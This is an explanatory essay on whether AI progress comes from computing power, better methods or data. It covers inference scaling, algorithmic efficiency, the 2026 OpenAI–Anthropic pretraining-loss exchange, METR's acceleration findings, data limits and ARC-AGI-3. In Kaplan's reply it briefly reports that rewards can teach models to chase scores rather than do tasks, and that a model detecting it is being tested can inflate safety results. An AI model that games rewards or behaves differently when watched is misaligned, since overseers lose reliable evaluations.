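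### More compute at inference

Developers can also give a trained model more computation for each task without changing the model. Multiplying 47 by 38 is difficult for a language model if it has to answer immediately, but each step is easy if it writes down that 47 × 40 is 1,880 and then subtracts 94. The model can also make several attempts. If each has a 10% chance of being right, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one right answer (1 − 0.9²⁰).

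Game programs use extra computation to look further ahead. If each turn offered ten possible moves, a chess program would have 10,000 lines of play to consider after four moves and a million after six. Jones found that training could replace some of this search. In Hex, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength.

A right answer among 20 attempts is useful only if the system can recognise it. Tests can do this for computer code, and proof checkers can do it for formal mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) contrasts these verifiable tasks with open-ended ones, where a person or another model has to judge the answers. More attempts also won't help if the model has no chance of solving a problem, and they are unnecessary if it nearly always succeeds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore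 predicts the largest gains somewhere in between.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The average gains differed greatly, but so did the increases in tokens. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by assuming that every tenfold increase in tokens brings the same gain.

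| Benchmark | Type of task | Increase in tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 10 times | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 78 times | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1.0 |
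| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual limit was already high. All six models were still improving when they reached the new limit. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Medical advice may depend more on what a model learned in training, or the automatic grader may have missed improvements.

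The figures for mathematics are less certain than they look, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gains varied widely between models. They also counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

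### Recalling facts and getting distracted

Longer reasoning seems to help much less with factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 models such questions without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Some models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they tried questions they had declined to answer when they reasoned less. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" won an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of a wrong answer.

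Zhao and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. If a model's parameters contain no information about the date, more computation on them can't supply it. Computation can supply the answer to a multiplication problem, because the question and the rules of arithmetic determine it.

Reasoning can still help recall under this theory, since a model may fail to find a fact that it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, much as listing an actor's films can help a person remember the actor's name. It also suggests that extra tokens allow useful computation regardless of their content.

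These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who mostly compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning rather than with no reasoning. Some reasoning helps a model recall what it knows, but adding more soon stops helping. On hard mathematics problems, models can keep improving for much longer. Both abilities therefore improve with inference compute at first, but they have different limits.

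More reasoning can also make a model worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple counting questions, for example how many fruits they had if they had an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability added. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. That comparison doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a confused model may also write more. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set its reasoning budget. They designed these tasks to expose weaknesses, and accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

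*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five cheaper models on mathematics, programming and tasks that involve using apps or a command line, allowing up to four times the tokens of a single attempt. In programming, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the example tests solved 31 more tasks across the five models and lost none. Writing three and asking the model to choose did worse than a single attempt, gaining 18 tasks but losing 61. The model often failed to name a choice. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, the method did better than a single attempt, with the same amount of computation as before.

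Extra computation is less able to improve performance on app tasks because a model can't always undo an action and try again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 49% of them in a single attempt, but only 34% when it reviewed its progress every two steps. Choosing between several plans before starting raised its score to at most 51%, far below the 93% that Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, reached in one attempt. In mathematics, extra computation raised Flash's score from 77% to 87%, compared with 95% for Opus. Extra computation therefore closed more than half of the gap between the two models in mathematics, but almost none of it in app use.

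## Has AI improved through more computing power or through better methods?

AI developers have used more computing power almost every year, and they have also found better ways to use it. Showing that growth in computing power explains most of AI's progress so far requires separating its effect from that of better methods.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually compare how much compute an older and a newer method need to reach the same result. Suppose a developer needed 10²² FLOP to reach a certain score in 2020 but only 10²¹ in 2023. Its methods have become ten times as efficient. If its largest training run also grew a hundredfold, its newest model is as good as one trained by the 2020 method with a thousand times the compute of its largest 2020 run. Researchers call this a thousandfold growth in effective compute. Because the two gains multiply, they measure each one in powers of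 ten, so compute contributed two of the three powers of ten and methods contributed one.

Effective compute is C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Nobody can observe A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that researchers usually take it to be the progress that training compute doesn't explain, much as economists attribute to technology the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Measured this way, A also includes the effect of better training data and any errors in the compute figures.

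Early estimates attributed a large share of progress to better methods. In a 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem, Katja Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace thought these figures were probably optimistic, because fields that progress quickly attract more attention and are easier to measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), who cite Grace's review in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

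Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that methods for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-millionfold over roughly the same period. Measured in powers of ten, methods contributed 4.3 and compute seven, so methods account for about 38% of the combined gain.

### When a better method needs a bigger computer

This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. If the saving grows with scale, there is more than one way to divide the credit between computing power and methods.

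The share of progress credited to a better method can depend on whether the method or the added compute comes first. Suppose a new method improves a small training run as much as ten times the compute would, and improves a run 10,000 times as large as much as 1,000 times the compute would. A developer who adopts the method and moves to the larger run gains seven powers of ten in effective compute (10,000 × 1,000). If the method comes first, it accounts for one of those powers and the larger run for six. If the larger run comes first, it accounts for four and the method for three. The method's share is therefore either 14% or 43%, although the final model is the same.

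*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the biggest change in language models was of this kind. Before 2017, many of the best models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, which replaced them, can look back at any earlier token directly. Gundlach's team trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to 2023 training budgets, the team estimated that the change from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

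Their second example is a change in how to split compute between model size and training text, from the split recommended in Kaplan's 2020 study to the one recommended by Hoffmann's team. The two splits work about equally well in small runs, but at 2023 compute budgets the newer one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

Most other improvements were small and saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size. The team removed newer components, such as a better way of marking each word's position, from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components had cut compute by less than a factor of two. Because their savings overlapped, all the tested changes since the LSTM together cut a small model's compute by a factor of about 8, not the 22 given by multiplying their separate savings.

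Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total 3,360-fold improvement in methods by 2023. Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale made up 88% of it. For someone training a model with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods might have improved 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Many recent transformers have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters to process each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but every model in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no progress after the first model.

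These results partly support the processing-power claim, because much of the apparent progress in methods depended on growing compute. But a developer who had kept the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times the compute to keep up. In economic terms, methods and compute are partly complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gains until the developer has enough compute to use them.

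Computing power also affects which methods researchers discover. A method that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable on a small computer, and may even look worse than the old one. This supports Moravec's argument that researchers with faster machines would find the right programs sooner.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from very small models. It also depends on how well the LSTMs were set up, and researchers have spent far more effort on learning to scale transformers. The two changes still accounted for most of the improvement when the team made the gap between the LSTM and transformer curves 25% larger or smaller. But the total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000. Better data may explain some of the difference, but the team ran no experiments on data. Their study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

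### Do the leading developers have a secret?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to divide the credit with data on finished models. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They then fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ T + period + company + remainder

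Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and T is training compute. The period term represents methods that spread through the whole industry, the company term represents a developer's own advantages, and the remainder covers everything else about a particular model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 when the score is 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%.

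Ten times the compute would raise a model's score by an estimated 0.79 in log-odds (β), which would take a score of 50% to 69%. With equal compute, models from the last of three periods scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take about 7.5 times as much (10^(0.69/0.79)), so shared methods had become about 7.5 times as efficient.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They mainly compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company advantages 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did much worse than the equation predicted for a model of its size.

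The large negative remainder is a reason for caution. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the figure in the data, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate. If the true amount were a tenth of that, compute would have added 2.1 instead of 2.9. Mertens and colleagues got the same broad result when they left out all models with such estimates.

The choice of sample matters more. An appendix separately fits the 61 larger models from major developers, which seem more relevant to the frontier. In that fit, ten times the compute adds only 0.47, while the period term is 0.80. Shared methods would then have the same effect as about 51 times as much compute, and growth in compute would explain 1.7 of the 2.5. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that 80% to 90% may be too high. The equation also assumes that a better method helps equally at every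 scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict. Neil Thompson worked on both studies.

Away from the frontier, methods matter much more. Among major developers, the smallest training run that could reach a corrected score of 15% shrank 50-fold over the period. The most efficient developer needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. Even within a single company, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from its compute as one near the bottom.

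Sara Hooker, a researcher who has long criticised the field's reliance on scale, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. The differences between smaller models in Mertens's data fit this view. However, some small models learn from the answers of a larger "teacher" model, and their compute totals leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Some of the apparent gain from better methods therefore comes from the teacher's training compute.

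A single exam may also give a misleading picture of progress. Ho and colleagues used the common scale behind the ECI and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their estimate of progress in algorithms was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The estimate relies on the scale's assumption that one number can describe a model. Estimates from benchmark scores also tend to count anything that raises those scores, including extra training on similar tasks, as a better algorithm.

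On Ho's scale, GPT-4o scored 1.77. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model, scored 2.09, while o3, which relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, scored 2.51. In late 2026, these models became central to a public disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Pachocki's single number

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that a single number, pretraining loss, largely describes a wide range of abilities. The paper gives figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code.

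A loss of 0.99 corresponds to guessing among e⁰·⁹⁹, or 2.7, equally likely tokens.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Equally likely tokens | What the model could do, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solve open problems in mathematics |

Pachocki said OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the last of those models began to produce groundbreaking results. He expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. In his account, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later training and prompting bring them out.

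This claim differs from the similar one about processing power because loss measures the result of training, whereas compute is one of the inputs. A developer can lower the loss with more compute, more text or a better method. If Pachocki is right, the common cause of many abilities is skill at prediction.

He also listed four faults of the measure. Companies use different test data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect progress after pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so progress will appear to slow as models approach it, even if each small fall brings a larger gain in ability.

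The third fault is serious for the period he described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so most of the improvement must have come from what happened after pretraining. The loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3.

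Some of the flat stretch may be measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token can rise even if the model hasn't got worse. Mowshowitz reported this concern. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact, but he doubted this himself. Some comparisons between companies may still be possible. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokeniser and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

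The causes are also hard to separate because text prediction and reinforcement learning improved over the same period. The model with a loss of 0.76 may have solved open problems because it predicted text better, because OpenAI had improved its reinforcement learning, or both. Pachocki matched abilities to levels of loss after the abilities had appeared, and acknowledged that nobody could have known in advance at what loss each one would appear.

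### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling study, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin), gives the losses next to scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
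| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies used different test data, so only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If the industry had agreed to cap pretraining, as Pachocki proposed, the cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

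Over a longer period, scores have risen as loss has fallen. Anthropic's most capable released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237 and scores 179.4, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225 and scores 186.3. But there are exceptions even among recent models. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored slightly lower (175.8 against 177.4).

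Pachocki could answer that o3's abilities were already latent in a base model like GPT-4o's, and that reinforcement learning only brought them out. This is hard to test, because researchers can measure an ability only by getting a model to use it. A fair experiment would apply the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses and measure how much their performance still depended on the loss. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 can't show that, because the two models differed in both loss and reinforcement learning.

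Kaplan agreed that loss is excellent for research and forecasting inside a company, but he had other objections to using it as a limit. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of training. A cap on pretraining would also encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. As preliminary evidence, he reported that among four recent Claude models, those with larger base models behaved better in automated safety tests. The largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so the result may be too favourable. He preferred to combine loss with benchmark scores, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring,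 and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

### Reinforcement learning uses compute too

Kaplan's figures are evidence against pretraining as the only driver of progress, but not against compute in general, because reinforcement learning also needs a lot of it. A language model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. Producing these 128 billion tokens takes about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Learning from the attempts takes more. None of this compute has to lower the model's pretraining loss. The finished model also uses more inference compute whenever it reasons at length.

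The change to reasoning models coincided with faster progress. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI noted that developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer costs much more.

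Besides compute, developers needed problems whose answers a program could check and a method, reinforcement learning, that turned extra attempts into better reasoning. As with the transformer, the method made more compute useful but needed that compute to be worthwhile.

### How much compute did Claude need?

The same day, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train. He said most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used much less. IT之家, another Chinese technology site, also reported this. Suleyman had put today's largest models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

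Comparing GPT-4.5 with Anthropic's newer models gives some of the best evidence against the view that ever larger training runs explain recent progress. If the outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, Anthropic trained far more capable models with less than a fortieth of the compute. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the newer models needed less than a quarter of GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues could not have seen this because their data ended in March 2025 and excluded reasoning models.

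Kaplan said algorithmic progress was so fast that it now drove most of the growth in capabilities. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, as AI makes research more productive. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. A company whose final training run is modest can therefore still use an enormous amount of compute to work out how to design it.

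### Why did progress speed up in 2026?

If compute grows at a steady rate and methods stay the same, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly. According to Jiqizhixin, METR found in its 24 November analysis that OpenAI's loss had instead fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before.

Pachocki attributed most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. He didn't separate the contributions of research and compute. METR also found that OpenAI's ECI scores had not accelerated as much, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had already been raising the scores while the loss stayed flat.

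METR had more information about Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data over about 11 weeks, including figures on training compute, and interviewed about 15 staff. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

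METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but training compute could still have been contributing to progress. Suppose scores used to rise by ten points a year, five of them from growing compute, and now rise by 19. If compute is still growing at its old rate, it still contributes five points a year but explains none of the extra nine. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although other causes had been important in late 2025.

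In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani reported two of METR's reasons for caution. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Outsiders can't check much of the argument, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

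Even if METR is right about training compute, it doesn't follow that compute in general was unimportant. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. One of his formulas, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

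Doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. The same acceleration therefore requires much less help from AI when research compute has grown too. Tadepalli gives METR's estimate of AI's share as 80%, and calculates that allowing for more research compute reduces it to less than half.

The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two very different estimates. Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula, but it does depend on Anthropic having increased its research compute along with the help it got from AI. The labour term also includes compute, because AI agents that write code and plan experiments run on chips. Researchers who compare training runs count these agents' discoveries as better methods, even though Anthropic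 pays for them as computing power.

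## Which abilities are held back by data, and can computing power replace it?

Researchers who divide the credit for AI's progress between compute and methods usually count better training data as a better method. Others think data deserves most of the credit, as the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge. He took six well-known breakthroughs and asked how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each.

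| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Near-human recognition of objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
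| Human-level play in 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, while the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that good algorithms often go unused until somebody collects the right data.

The comparison leaves out computing power. Computers improved every year, so if speed had been the limit, a fast enough machine would also have appeared shortly before each breakthrough. That explanation fits chess better than a lack of data does. Deep Blue's dataset was a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but the machine also relied on its special chips, and later programs learned to play far better without seeing any human games. The Atari "dataset" consists of games that a program can play as often as its computer allows, so much of that data came from computation.

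### How much text is left?

Language models learn mainly from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the public stock good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already allows for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

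Their previous forecast, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed it because better methods had, in effect, increased the supply. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once.

Under Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need roughly 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run with the same amount of computing would need about 58 trillion tokens.

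*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. Under Hoffmann's rule, four times the compute requires twice the text, so demand would rise from 18 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion in about four years. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching that point could take much longer.

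The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, shows no sign of a data shortage so far. But the test text was program code, and companies can produce more data in programming more easily than in most other fields.

New web pages are also becoming a less useful source of human writing. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports the results of running an AI-writing detector on a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The detector flagged 10% of all pages and more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. It makes mistakes, but probably too few to change the conclusion, since it flagged only about 1% of pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

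### Learning from little experience

A child hears about five to ten million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. That is about 120,000 times as many words as the 13-year-old has heard.

The comparison is partly unfair because the models learn law, medicine and dozens of languages from all that text. Children also see, hear and touch things, and by Cannell's estimate a person takes in about 2,000 times as many bits as GPT-3 did. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk too, so sight can't explain most of the difference. People seem to have much better sample efficiency, meaning they learn more from the same amount of data or experience.

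François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is its efficiency at acquiring new skills, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how unfamiliar the new tasks are. Suppose two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand. The first is more intelligent by this definition. A developer who buys enough computing power to play millions of games can produce a skilful program without making it any more intelligent in this sense.

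The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, tries to measure this efficiency with small computer games. Chollet (2026) explains that it avoids language and outside knowledge. Players get no instructions, so they must find out by experiment what their actions do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

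(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes twice as many actions as this person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

People can solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.37% when the test came out in March 2026. Models then improved very quickly. The table combines results from The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation (which runs the test), and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the developer's own system to preserve the model's earlier reasoning.

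| Model | Results reported in | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's own setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

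This doesn't make Astra as sample-efficient as a person in Chollet's full sense, because the score doesn't account for what a model learned before the test. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than that predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

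The score also doesn't count how much a model computes between moves. A model can use computation to work out what an action would do instead of trying it, so processing power can replace some experience of the game. Astra's results are mixed evidence for this. In the standard setup, its score rose from 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% at the highest, but it scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none". With OpenAI's setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Astra seems to have gained more from remembering its earlier reasoning than from reasoning for longer.

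### Learning from games against oneself

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how completely computing power can replace human data in the right conditions. Given a chess position, its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. These estimates start out random. The program plays both sides of a game, using the estimates to search a few moves ahead, until the rules determine the result. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

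AlphaZero overtook the best existing chess program after four hours of training. In its full nine-hour run it played 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. AlphaZero learned very little from each game, but it succeeded because thousands of chips could play games very quickly and the rules of chess determined the result of every game correctly.

### Keeping the answers that pass a check

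Developers use a similar method for programming and mathematics. A model produces many problems and answers, and the developer trains the next model on those that pass a check, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. The method works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

A model that rarely solves a problem will usually solve it at least once if it makes enough attempts. Training on the successful attempts should then make it succeed more often, so that it can try harder problems. Someone still has to provide the problems and a way to check the answers, but not written solutions.

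During training, as at inference, tests can check program code, and proof checkers can verify each step of a mathematical argument once a researcher has written the problem in a formal language such as Lean. DeepMind trained AlphaProof by having it try to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. In 2024, AlphaProof helped solve enough International Mathematical Olympiad problems for a silver medal.

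When a model is usually wrong, a check on its answers must reject nearly all the wrong ones to produce good training data. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time on hard problems, and the check passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will pass 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so 83% of the new training data will be wrong. More compute would produce more data of the same poor quality. If the check passed only one in 10,000 wrong answers, about 1% of the data would be wrong.

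Proof checkers easily meet this standard, although they can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Tests for code are less dependable, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought to test.

### Unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text

Ordinary prose can't be checked automatically the way a proof can, but a developer can train a model on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over a text are almost as useful as new text, but that the benefit of further passes soon fades.

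Kim and colleagues asked how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text so that they could train models far larger than Hoffmann's rule recommends. The usual approach of making more passes over the text and adding parameters soon failed. The models began to overfit, meaning they memorised accidental details of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

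The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. The model can keep a large value only if the text repeatedly supports it, which makes accidental details harder to memorise. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, bigger models were always better, and their loss followed the formula

L = 0.05/N¹·⁰² + 3.43

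where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 3.60 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

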